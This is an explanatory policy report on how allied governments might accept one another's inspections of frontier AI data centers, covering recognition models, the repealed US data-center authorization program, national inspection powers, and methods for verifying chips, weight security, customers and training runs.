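# Mutual recognition of AI data-center inspections among allied governments

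## What it means to accept another government's inspection

Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's inspections or certificates in place of its own. Allied governments already do this, in different forms, for medicine factories, aircraft and, through an agreement called Common Criteria, the security of computer products. The large data centers where companies train and run artificial intelligence are a newer candidate.

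Take an invented case. A US company builds a data center in Norway and fills it with tens of thousands of the specialized chips that AI needs. The company is the operator: it runs the building, the power supply, the network and the guards. It rents the machines out to tenants. A British AI developer trains its models there, and a Japanese bank and a Canadian insurer run theirs. The governments in London, Tokyo and Ottawa each want to know that the site is secure and safely run. So does Oslo, because Norway is the host state, the state on whose territory the building stands. (Washington may take an interest too, since the company is American, but four governments are enough for now.)

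Much of the worry concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the owner may not notice the theft for a long time because the original stays in place. Training the most capable models takes a very large number of chips working together, and only a few sites in the world, called frontier compute facilities, are big enough. Because there are so few, inspecting all of them is feasible, and a failure at any one is serious.

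Each of the four governments could send its own team. Alternatively, Norway (the inspecting state) could inspect, and the other three (the recognizing states) could accept its result. How much the recognizing states would give up depends on what exactly they accept.

### Who checks, and against what

An inspection is an examination of a place, product or process at a given time. Inspectors walk the halls, open the cabinets, read the access logs and record what they find. They usually work for a public authority or a body it appoints, either of which can be called an inspectorate. An audit checks whether an organization's own controls exist and work, for instance whether the operator cancels a guard's pass on the day he leaves the job. Auditors work largely from records and interviews, and many come from private firms that the operator pays. Certification is a formal statement by an independent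 body that something meets a stated standard, normally based on an inspection, an audit or a test.

Conformity assessment means any way of establishing that something meets a requirement. In *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) list inspection, licensing, testing and certification as forms of it. They also describe the supplier's declaration of conformity, a company's own written assurance that it has followed the rules. Accreditation bodies check that the laboratories and certifiers are competent.

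An inspection requires a rule to check against, but the rule and the check are separate matters. The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis and the lawyer Gregory Shaffer emphasize this difference in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (2005). For rules, they see a range of options, from one common rule to full acceptance of each other's different rules. They see no such range for checks. Nobody is about to set up a world enforcement agency, so a state either checks for itself or recognizes somebody else's check. Even if Norway, Britain, Japan and Canada adopted an identical security standard, each could still send its own team to inspect the same data center.

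### Four terms that people mix up

Harmonization makes countries' rules the same, while equivalence lets the rules differ but treats them as the same on the ground that they give the same protection. Suppose Norway requires two guards at the door of a server hall, while Japan requires one guard and a fingerprint reader. Japan could judge the Norwegian rule equivalent without changing its own. Correia de Brito and colleagues explain that under an equivalence agreement, the importing country makes this judgment and may do so case by case.

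*A review of international initiatives on pharmaceutical regulatory reliance and recognition* reproduces the World Health Organization's definition of reliance, under which a regulator may take another authority's work into account, or give it significant weight, when reaching its own decision. A glossary from the US National Academies adds that the relying authority remains responsible for what it decides. The medical-device regulators' forum IMDRF (2026) counts recognition as one form of reliance, but it is clearer to separate the two by who decides. With reliance, Japan reads the Norwegian report and makes its own decision, whereas with mutual recognition each country accepts the other's result in place of its own. Verdier (2011), in *Mutual Recognition in International Finance*, similarly describes each financial regulator as accepting the other's regulation or supervision as an adequate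 substitute for its own.

Recognition can rest on harmonized rules, equivalent rules, or the importing side's rules, according to the consumer network TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001). Trade agreements mostly use the importing side's rules. Under such agreements, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues, a government accepts only that named bodies abroad are competent to test goods against its own requirements, and it gives up none of its objectives. Recognition of another government's rules is far rarer. Correia de Brito and colleagues found two examples, the European Union and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, both of which depend on unusually deep integration.

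Under the common trade model, Norwegian inspectors would visit the Norwegian site once with four checklists. This would save airfares but not much work, because the inspectors would have to learn British, Japanese and Canadian rules. Nicolaïdis and Shaffer describe the same problem in trade, where the burden of coping with different rules moves from the importing country to the exporting one, which passes the cost on to firms. They report that the European Commission reviewed its own agreements in 2004, concluded that this model had proven unattainable, and favored agreements built on equivalent or common standards. The four governments would therefore do well to bring their requirements closer together before they share inspections. International bodies already discuss compatible AI rules, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) names mutual recognition as one way to get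 them, but that discussion is about regulation in general and does not cover inspections.

### Facts, verdicts and certificates

A government can accept another government's findings, verdict, or certificate without accepting what follows from it. Suppose Norwegian inspectors find that eleven former employees still held working passes to the server hall in March. Their verdict, after weighing this with their other findings, is that the site nevertheless meets the access-control requirement. The Norwegian authority then issues a certificate, which has legal consequences, such as permission to store the weights of the most capable models. Nicolaïdis and Shaffer draw a similar distinction for trade in goods, where an agreement may cover only test data and inspection reports, or may extend to final approval.

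If Japan accepts only the facts, it takes Norway's word for the eleven stale passes and draws its own conclusion. Its officials may tolerate them at a site where a bank runs a customer-service model but not at one that holds frontier weights. This is reliance, and it leaves Japan a great deal of discretion. But Japan can reassess only what the Norwegian inspectors recorded, and Norway chose which logs they read.

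Suppose Canada accepts the verdict of Norway's inspectors on a data center. It no longer judges for itself how many outdated access passes are too many. It still decides what a passing verdict permits, and could require extra safeguards before a Canadian insurer moves medical records to the site. Because a verdict is only meaningful relative to a standard, Canada must also accept Norway's standard, agree on a common one, or have the Norwegian inspectors apply Canada's.

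Britain goes furthest by accepting the legal effect of the Norwegian certificate. British law then treats the certificate as if a British inspectorate had issued it, and the developer may rely on it to begin training. The British government makes no decision of its own in individual cases, but it can choose whether to join the agreement and, later, whether to suspend or leave it.

Where the stakes are high, governments have generally not gone as far as Britain's position. For medicines, Correia de Brito and colleagues found agreements that cover manufacturing inspections but none that cover approval of the medicines themselves.

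### What recognition saves and what it risks

The most obvious benefit of recognition is fewer inspections. If four allies have one frontier compute facility each, and each ally wants assurance about all four, they need sixteen inspections a round if they inspect separately and four if they accept one another's results. In general, *n* governments with an interest in *s* sites need *n* × *s* inspections without recognition and *s* with it.

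Inspectors are also scarce, and those who understand both chip clusters and physical security are likely to be especially scarce. Nicolaïdis and Shaffer cite a US Food and Drug Administration official who said not having to test in Europe would free the agency to look harder at products made elsewhere, such as surgical gloves from Malaysia. The World Health Organization's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) makes the same argument, that an authority that uses the work of others can concentrate on tasks only it can do. Local inspectors also know local conditions and can visit more often.

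The third consideration is secrecy. In *Balancing benefits and costs*, a chapter of a 1997 working paper, Nicolaïdis set out the general case for and against recognition. One benefit she lists is protection against importing governments learning a product's secrets while testing it. This protection matters more for data centers, because a report on a site's weak points is what a thief would want, and four separate inspections put four such reports in four archives.

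The evidence that recognition delivers these savings is weaker than the argument that it should. In a 2016 OECD study, Correia de Brito and colleagues found that mutual recognition agreements tend to increase trade, but they found no empirical evidence that the agreements save regulators any work. Officials widely regard them as expensive to negotiate and maintain, and Japan gave that expense as its reason for unilaterally approving certain foreign test bodies instead. The best-documented example, the 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU, covered six sectors, but only two were operating when the study appeared. Medicines, one of the sectors that failed, was restarted in 2017. The study also found that such agreements had hardly emerged in heavily regulated industries like chemicals and cars, and that they had little or nothing to do with managing risks across borders. A frontier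 compute facility is a high-risk site, and the whole purpose of inspecting it is to manage a cross-border risk. The record of ordinary trade agreements is therefore weak support for recognition here, and the three precedents in medicines, aviation and computer security matter more.

Despite its savings, recognition carries one large risk, because one inspectorate's error can mislead every government that relies on it. Suppose any single team has a 1 in 5 chance of missing a hidden flaw. If four teams work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. If only Norway inspects, the chance is still 1 in 5, and a miss gives all four governments the same false assurance. The real gap is smaller, because teams that read the same documents and see only what the operator shows them will tend to miss the same things. If their errors coincide completely, the last three visits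 add nothing. Separate inspections also help everyone only if the team that finds the flaw tells the others. But unless the teams' errors coincide completely, recognition gives up some protection.

Nicolaïdis raises further objections in *Balancing benefits and costs*. The inspecting state may lack the capacity to inspect properly, and if something a foreign authority approved harms a citizen, it is unclear who is accountable. If a British developer lost its model weights at a Norwegian data center, a British minister would find it hard to tell Parliament that the inspection was Norway's responsibility. Governments have this concern even when they formally keep the final decision. APACMed's *Reg Reliance Report 2026* (2026), from a medical-technology industry association, records fears that reliance dilutes national authority, although reliance frameworks explicitly do not change who holds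 final responsibility.

Another worry is that Norway will go easy on the operator because it wants the investment. Nicolaïdis found little concrete evidence for such a race to the bottom. She argues that regulators care about their own objectives, and that they usually assume they will deal with their partners again and that their partners can see how they behave. The last assumption is weaker for data centers, because much of what inspectors write will be secret, and partners who can't see the reports can't tell whether they have become lenient.

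### Recognition with conditions

In its pure form, mutual recognition means that what is lawful in one country is lawful in the other. Nicolaïdis and Shaffer argue that in practice recognition is always conditional, or "managed", and that governments can adjust it along four dimensions. They use "host" for the importing state, which does the recognizing. With a data center, the host state is where the building stands, and it will usually be the one inspecting. For Norway and Japan, the adjustments might look like this.

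| What the parties adjust | What Japan might ask for |
|---|---|
| Prior conditions | Japanese observers attend two Norwegian inspections, and officials compare the two security standards, before anything takes effect |
| Automaticity | A Norwegian result counts only after Japanese officials have had 30 days to read the report and object |
| Scope | Recognition covers guards, doors and passes and leaves out the computer network |
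| Guarantees afterward | Norway reports every change in its rules, Japan may join any visit, and either side may suspend |

The parties can trade these terms against each other. If Japan knows little about the Norwegian inspectorate, it can begin with a narrow scope and a long period for objections, then widen the scope and shorten the period as it gains experience. On this account, confidence should grow in the meantime. Nicolaïdis and Shaffer distinguish confidence from trust, a subjective relation between particular people. Confidence rests on continually updated knowledge of how the other system works, and it is more likely to survive when the officials who built it retire.

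An EU proposal shows the political risk of leaving the conditions out. In 2004, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let service firms work across the EU largely under their home country's rules. It met fierce opposition, and the version that passed did not include mutual recognition. Nicolaïdis and Schmidt (2007) attribute this partly to drafters who overlooked the EU's experience with managed recognition, and partly to a change in the political climate as poorer countries joined.

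The last safeguard is the right to leave, which Nicolaïdis and Shaffer call the "nuclear option" and say mutual recognition agreements generally contain. In another chapter of the 1997 working paper, *Implementing MRAs*, Nicolaïdis treats recognition as an insecure contract in which one side promises sound supervision and the other promises to accept it. Such a contract holds better when each party can credibly threaten to leave, so she advises the parties to specify in advance what would justify leaving, and even to consider trial periods. The threat is credible only if a party can see that the other's supervision has slipped, has access to fair arbitration, and can resume that supervision itself.

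A government that has relied on another's inspections will find it difficult to take the job back. If it has sent no inspectors abroad for six years, it may have none left who know how to inspect a frontier compute facility. If Japan withdrew its recognition, the bank would have to move its models to another site, which could take months if there was space elsewhere at all. An importing country can at least stop the next shipment of a faulty product, but withdrawing recognition does nothing about weights that somebody copied while it was in force.

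## Which inspections of AI data centers exist today

As of December 2026, no government appears to have agreed to accept another's inspection of an AI data center. Such an agreement would have few inspections to cover. Some governments may inspect data centers for general cybersecurity, and some may examine AI models, but none seems to require regular inspections of the sites where companies train the most capable models.

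The United States had the closest thing to an inspection regime for foreign AI data centers. It existed on paper for about two years, until the government abolished it in November 2026.

### The US program for foreign data centers

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them from China's military. Suppliers need a license to ship them to many countries. In October 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, adapted an older program for companies in China and India to cover data centers (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). BIS would examine a data center in advance, and if it approved the operator as a "validated end user", suppliers could ship chips to that site without applying for individual licenses.

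The application required the operator to describe the guards and monitoring at each location, its rules for staff access, its network, its personnel vetting and its incident response plan. A cloud provider also had to explain how it identified its tenants and controlled what they could access. BIS also asked how much computing power each use required and, unless the law forbade disclosure, who the current and potential customers were. The operator had to disclose its dealings with governments and armed forces, and show how it would keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of its supply chain. Inspectors at the Norwegian site in the earlier example would want most of the same documents.

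BIS also planned to consider whether the host government had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the chips, and it told interested companies that their governments would have to approach the Commerce and State Departments. These assurances appear in BIS's explanation of the rule, but the regulation itself mentions only the host country's export controls and its support for international control regimes.

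A committee of officials from several departments, including Defense, Energy and State, then decided whether to grant approval. It could attach conditions, such as a ban on access for people working for blacklisted companies or a limit on the computing power the site sold to certain countries. It could also revise, suspend or revoke the approval.

Every applicant had to sign a statement agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials. The committee could ask for a visit before it approved a site, and afterward BIS could ask to see the operator's records on the premises. The 2024 rule set no schedule for visits, but it required the operator to report each January and July which chips it held, when they had arrived and who had received them, how it was using its computing power, and what each customer did with its share.

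A government normally has no legal right to send officials into a building in another country. The signed statement solved this problem. The United States made entry a condition of supplying the chips, and the operator accepted because it wanted faster deliveries. But an inspection right obtained this way lasts only as long as the operator needs the faster deliveries. If the chips at a site stopped needing a license, the conditions attached to them lapsed as well, although BIS could still review the records of earlier shipments.

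The program has three weaknesses as a model for allies. First, US officials were looking mainly for missing chips and computing power that reached the wrong customer, and the theft of model weights was at most a secondary concern. Second, there was no detailed standard to inspect against in 2024. BIS referred to relevant publications of NIST, the US standards agency, and otherwise left applicants to describe their own arrangements. Third, the program covered only countries for which chips needed a license, minus those under a US arms embargo. This excluded data centers in Norway, Britain, Japan and Canada, which needed no license.

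Even in the countries the program covered, the host government gave assurances and US officials carried out the inspections. The rule did not provide for a host-country inspectorate whose findings BIS could use.

### How the program ended

Three months later, in January 2025, the departing Biden administration made the program part of the much larger AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide license requirement that exempts eighteen allies and partners, including all four governments in the invented case. The rule split the data-center program into two kinds of approval. A "universal" approval would let a company from the United States or certain allied and partner countries build in most of the world if it kept at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in those countries. A "national" approval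 would cover specified locations up to a specified size.

BIS also added security guidelines, which were closer to something an inspector could use. *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required an operator to have a record of meeting established physical, cyber and personnel security standards for large data centers, or a credible plan to meet them.

The guidelines had almost no time to have an effect before BIS announced in May 2025, under the Trump administration, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS did not repeal the rule then, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it was unclear from that point which parts remained valid. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that the guidelines were still in the regulations in late August 2026. BIS repealed the rule through an interim final rule that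 took effect on November 19, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the data-center authorization among the provisions that the interim rule removed.

It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data center under the program, and no visit seems to have been made public. BIS would have added approved operators to a published list. On the program's first day, as one would expect, that list held only companies in China and India from the older program. BIS forecast only ten applications, and the AI Diffusion Rule rewrote the program little more than three months after it began. Neither Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) nor A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) mentions an approved data center that would lose its status, although both law firms were writing for companies that would want to know. BIS probably approved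 few sites or none, so the program offers a design to study but hardly any experience.

### Questions about customers instead of visits

The new rule instead addresses chip rental, because a Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them in a third country. According to Katten, a supplier now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is 2.5 percent of the chips in a hall of 30,000 H100s.

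To show that it does not know of a forbidden use, the supplier must collect information on how the data center checks its customers and who owns them. According to Holland & Knight, if the operator refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of such a use. The rule can also cover chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs authorization from BIS before it later starts renting this much capacity to such a company.

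The Norwegian operator would therefore have to show its chip supplier who owns the British developer, the Japanese bank and the Canadian insurer. It would also have to ask whom the developer works for. If the developer used enough of the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the supplier would need a license, even though the data center is in Norway and the developer is British.

A supplier can do all of this without visiting the data center. Customer checks would show who rents the machines, but not whether former employees still have working passes. BIS sends officials to some foreign buyers to confirm that goods are where the exporter shipped them, but these visits are not security inspections.

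The United States still approves recipients in advance for one ally. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) describes a July 2026 rule under which named organizations in the United Arab Emirates may receive advanced chips without a license. They include government agencies, certain US-headquartered AI companies and two Emirati companies. The approval for the two Emirati companies expires in April 2027 unless BIS acts. Like the abolished data-center program, the rule has BIS decide beforehand whom to trust, but it lists organizations, whereas the program tied each approval to particular sites.

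### What allied governments may inspect at home

A government can pass laws within its own borders, so it does not need chips as leverage there. Existing laws cover either AI models or the buildings that house computers, and legal power over one gives little access to the other.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Its officials, or experts it appoints, may demand access to a model through the developer's programming interface or to its source code. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to protect the models' physical infrastructure. But Article 92 gives the Commission no right to enter a data center. The Commission can ask a developer how it protects the site, but would have trouble verifying the answer.

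The EU law that applies to the building itself is NIS2, the 2022 cybersecurity directive. It allows national authorities to carry out on-site inspections and random checks at large data-center providers and to order security audits. Authorities may therefore inspect a building where an AI developer rents space from such a provider. A developer that builds its own data center may fall outside this part of the law, because the directive does not treat a company's in-house data center as a data-center service.

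NIS2 also comes close to mutual recognition. A data-center provider answers to the authorities of the member state where it has its main establishment, even for sites elsewhere in the EU. If a Dutch company runs a data center in Finland, the Dutch authority is responsible for it and can ask the Finnish authority to inspect the site. This works because both countries apply the same directive within the same legal order.

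Under DORA, a regulation on the digital resilience of banks and insurers, EU financial supervisors may inspect technology companies that they have designated as critical to the financial sector. They may inspect premises outside the EU if the company consents and the local authorities do not object. This is probably the clearest legal route by which one government's inspectors could enter a data center abroad today. But DORA is meant to keep banks running, and it covers a frontier compute facility only if the operator has been designated as critical to finance.

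Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend security regulation to most data centers of one megawatt or more, and to in-house ones of ten megawatts or more. Frontier AI data centers use far more than ten megawatts, so the bill would cover a site that an AI developer built for itself. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests AI models, but this depends on agreements with developers.

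Norway, the host in the invented case, has required data-center operators to register since 2025, and its communications authority, Nkom, supervises their security. If Norway inspected on behalf of Britain, Japan and Canada, Nkom would be an obvious candidate to do it.

Other allies have uneven powers:

- **South Korea.** Under the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, officials who suspect a violation may enter an AI company's premises and examine its records. Large data centers came under disaster-management rules after a fire in October 2022 knocked out the country's main messaging service.
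- **Australia.** The law on critical infrastructure covers data storage and processing. The government can order a vulnerability assessment of computer systems that it has declared nationally significant.
- **Canada.** Bill C-8, as the government introduced it in June 2025, would let regulators inspect the critical computer systems of banks, telecommunications companies, and energy and transport operators. Data centers are not on the bill's list of vital services.
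- **Japan.** The AI law of 2025 is mainly about promoting research and use. It contains no penalties and relies on companies to cooperate.

If Japan wanted an allied government's inspection report on a frontier compute facility, whether it could get one would depend on which ally it asked. Korean officials could enter in some circumstances, EU authorities could enter most commercial sites, and Canadian officials might have no suitable power. Authorities that have the power to inspect are usually not required to use it, and developers can generally start training without an inspection.

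### Private auditors

The United States is moving toward private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 both concern independent audits of AI, and the 2025 text of the California bill would require auditors to enroll with a state agency. In September 2026, six technology companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors of their internal controls, but courts cannot enforce it.

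Such audits could eventually help foreign governments, because an auditor who has examined how a developer guards its weights has information that Norwegian or Japanese officials would want. A foreign government would still have to consider who pays the auditor and who checks the auditor's competence. An audit of a developer's internal controls may also cover only the developer's own organization. If the developer rents its machines, the audit may miss the guards, locks and cabling, which belong to someone else.

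### Partnerships that mention recognition

One recent text between allies uses the word "recognition". On October 13, 2026, Britain and Canada renewed an AI partnership that dates from 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices".

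Canada and Britain hope to recognize practices under this partnership, so Canadian officials could accept a British security requirement as good enough without knowing whether a particular site in Britain meets it. The partnership does not appoint an inspectorate to check, list the sites it covers or give legal effect to anyone's report. The two governments also plan to collaborate on standards but have not yet named one.

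Other parts of the partnership could be useful later. The governments will explore staff exchanges, which can teach officials how a partner works. They also intend to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Inspection reports might be shared the same way. In the invented case, however, only Britain and Canada belong to the Five Eyes, so this channel would exclude Japan and Norway, whose inspectors would write the report. The partnership's coordinated evaluations involve the two countries' AI institutes, which specialize in testing AI systems rather than examining buildings.

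The Pax Silica declaration is broader and looser. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 with partners including Japan and South Korea to make the AI supply chain more secure, from minerals to chips to computing. The signatories want data centers, among other technologies, to be trustworthy, but they set up no procedure for checking whether a given data center is.

### Why recognition needs a duty to inspect

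Mutual recognition therefore has no starting point, because a foreign inspection can only replace one that the recognizing state would otherwise require. For example, a state may require an importer of medicines to show that the factory has passed an inspection, and under mutual recognition it accepts a foreign inspection as proof.

The three recognizing states could offer the Norwegian operator little today. Japan has no general rule that a bank may run its models only in a data center that has passed an AI security inspection, so a Norwegian certificate would not relieve the bank of any requirement. The same is true for the Canadian insurer. Britain could promise to treat the certificate as its own, but the promise would have no legal effect because a British developer needs no such certificate to begin training.

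The expected savings also shrink. The earlier estimate of a drop from sixteen inspections to four assumed that each government would otherwise inspect every site. Governments probably carry out almost no dedicated inspections today, so an agreement would add about four. That may be worth doing for security, but not as a way to cut costs, and operators who expect no visits have little reason to welcome it.

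A government can rely on an ally's inspections before its own law requires any. Japan, for example, could learn a good deal from a Norwegian report even if no Japanese law demanded one. A government could also start with its own purchases, requiring any data center that holds its sensitive work to have been inspected recently by a named inspectorate, at home or abroad. This would give operators a reason to let inspectors in, much as faster access to chips did under the US program.

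One advantage of starting early is that each government could put the duty to inspect AI data centers and the terms of recognition in one law. The law would require inspection of the frontier compute facilities on its territory and specify whose inspections it accepts for facilities abroad. For medicines and other traded goods, governments built their inspection systems separately and then spent years trying to connect them.

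## Choosing what inspectors check and by what standard

A law that requires inspections of frontier compute facilities has to say what the inspectors examine. "Secure and safely run" is too broad for two governments to agree on, because inspectors can confirm some parts of it in an afternoon, while nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm others. It helps to divide the claim into five objects of inspection:

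- the physical and cyber security around the model weights
- the number and location of the chips
- who uses the computers
- what work the computers do, such as a training run that a tenant has declared
- the safety controls on the models that run inside

A recognizing state needs to know what evidence inspectors can collect on each item they check, whether one visit is enough, and whether a second team would reach the same finding. If two competent teams would record different things about the same data hall, Japan gives up what its own inspectors would have recorded when it accepts Norway's record instead.

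Most research on checking AI data centers is about rivals, such as the United States and China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide what it is doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread a large training run over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. Allies face an easier problem because the host government is normally on the inspectors' side. The party with something to hide is more likely to be the operator or a tenant, which can't forge customs records or order a national intelligence service to help. Some methods that would fail against a hostile state may therefore be good enough between allies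 such as Norway and Japan, unless the host government is protecting the operator.

### Counting the chips

The number and location of chips are the easiest things to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras, whereas the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research first.

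Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe such a visit by BIS or an accredited auditor. Before the visit, the operator sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the inventory and with what the operator reported to BIS. They take photographs that record the time and place, and list any discrepancies in their report.

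These checks depend on a list of the chips that should be in the data center. BIS's export records show what suppliers shipped, which may differ from what is there today. Chips shipped to Norway need no license, so there may be no official list of them. In that case, the Norwegian government would first have to require the operator to keep one.

Inspectors can check a small sample of the chips. If 1 percent of the chips are missing or fake, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The probability is almost the same whether the hall holds 30,000 chips or 100,000. If only 0.1 percent are missing or fake, it falls to 26 percent, and one team could easily find a problem that another misses. Governments can avoid most such disagreements by agreeing in advance on the smallest shortfall they want to detect and choosing the sample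 size to match.

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize fakes. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already left for China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet, look for tampered labels and make sure that the equipment works. A slower but stronger check is to switch a chip on and have it prove its identity with its built-in cryptographic key.

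A chip count can be out of date the next day, so governments that worry about chips leaving the site need a way to check between visits. Avellar and Grunewald discuss several options. Staff can carry a camera through the hall while an auditor tells them where to point it, although AI-generated video makes this easier to fake than a visit. An authority can also pick a few chips at random and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby office.

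A third option is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometers from the server. A basic version already works on Nvidia's H100 chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million for developing the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. An adversary who took over the servers, or who had access to unusually fast lines, could falsify the result.

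These checks don't find chips that the operator never declared. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing design information verification from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors compare a building with its declared plans, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure that it has no hidden rooms, which in an AI data center could hold a second cluster. Inspectors can also roughly check the declared number of chips against the site's electricity use. Thirty thousand H100s draw at most about 21 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment add to that, but an operator that declared only those chips would need to explain why its site uses 80 megawatts.

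Design checks are harder for a second team to repeat than a chip count. A government that joins the agreement after the walls are up cannot watch the construction, so it has to accept the host's record of it or rely on weaker evidence. Baker and colleagues treat these checks as a supplement, partly because an operator could put undeclared chips in a different building. Avellar and Grunewald recall a similar failure in the Agency's early inspections, which concentrated on declared facilities and did not detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

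### Protecting the weights

On an ordinary visit, inspectors can collect a lot of evidence about the security of model weights. They can try the doors, compare the list of working passes with the list of employees, see where the cameras point, read the network equipment's settings, and ask the night shift what they would do if an alarm went off. They can also check who has permission to copy the weights and whether one person can do it alone.

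Inspectors can measure some physical protections, such as a limit on the speed of outgoing connections. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could send it out in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but would need about nine days at ten megabits per second. If the machines that store the weights have only a slow outgoing connection, an inspector can confirm the limit on the spot, and so can anyone who comes later.

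Walls and cabling change slowly, while passwords, software and permissions may change every day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends periodic deep reviews of whatever changes slowly, extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of things like software settings. For a data center, this would mean combining site visits with a continuous feed of configuration data to at least the inspecting state.

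Two teams that checked the same list of passes would find the same former employees on it, but they may disagree about penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. A skilled team might reach the model weights in a week, while a weaker one might give up after three days and report that the defenses held. A failed attempt is informative only if readers know how hard the testers tried, so the report should state how many people worked on the test, for how long, with what tools, and with what access at the start.

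An inspection of the building also doesn't cover what the tenant controls. The British developer may hold the keys to its own weights and decide which of its London staff can use them, so it would have to agree to an inspection too.

### Who the customers are

Checking who uses the computers hardly requires a visit, as with the new US rule on chip rental. The evidence is in contracts, payment records, company registers and the operator's own customer checks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud providers' billing and technical records are in the top category, because providers already collect data on which chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari rates customer identity checks one step lower, at "near-term". A single provider can do them easily, but a customer it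 turns away can divide its work among several others.

If allies such as Norway and Canada record customers and their chip-hours in the same format, they could combine their records and identify a company that rents a moderate amount in each country but a large amount in total. Neither government would notice this from its own inspections.

Two teams that read the same contracts will list the same direct customers, but they may well disagree about who is behind them, because ownership can run through several countries and one government may have better registers or intelligence than another. Governments may also use different blacklists. Norway could truthfully report that a tenant is a Singaporean company owned by an investment fund, and Japan could object to the fund even though Norway does not. It would be sensible for governments to recognize each other's findings on names, ownership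 records and usage figures, but decide for themselves whether a customer is acceptable. The operator would also have to report changes of tenant between inspections.

### What the computers are doing

Checking the work itself is much harder. Assume that the British developer declares a six-week training run at the Norwegian site. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, inspectors would have to establish four things:

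1. The developer produced the model in the way it declared.
2. The model, the data and the code comply with the rules.
3. The other chips at known sites were not doing large amounts of undeclared work.
4. Nobody has a hidden cluster somewhere else.

A violator needs to beat only one of the four checks, so the whole scheme is about as reliable as the weakest of them.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four points. Three use equipment: security features built into the AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence work.

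Governments could start using the layers that rely on people fairly soon. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But they are unsure how reliable these layers are, since a violator might involve only a few loyal people. They expect a determined violator could get around the equipment-based layers until there has been substantial research. Current AI chips, for example, probably have security flaws that manufacturers can't repair after production.

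One proposed method is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the unfinished model as it trains. Inspectors choose two successive copies at random, rerun the training from the earlier one with the declared data and code, and check whether the result approximately matches the later one. Two teams should reach the same answer if they agree beforehand how close the match must be. But they have to rerun the training on computers that both sides trust, so that the developer's secrets stay safe and the result is genuine. Scher and Thiergart say this would be very difficult. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might fabricate copies that pass the test, so inspectors would need further checks.

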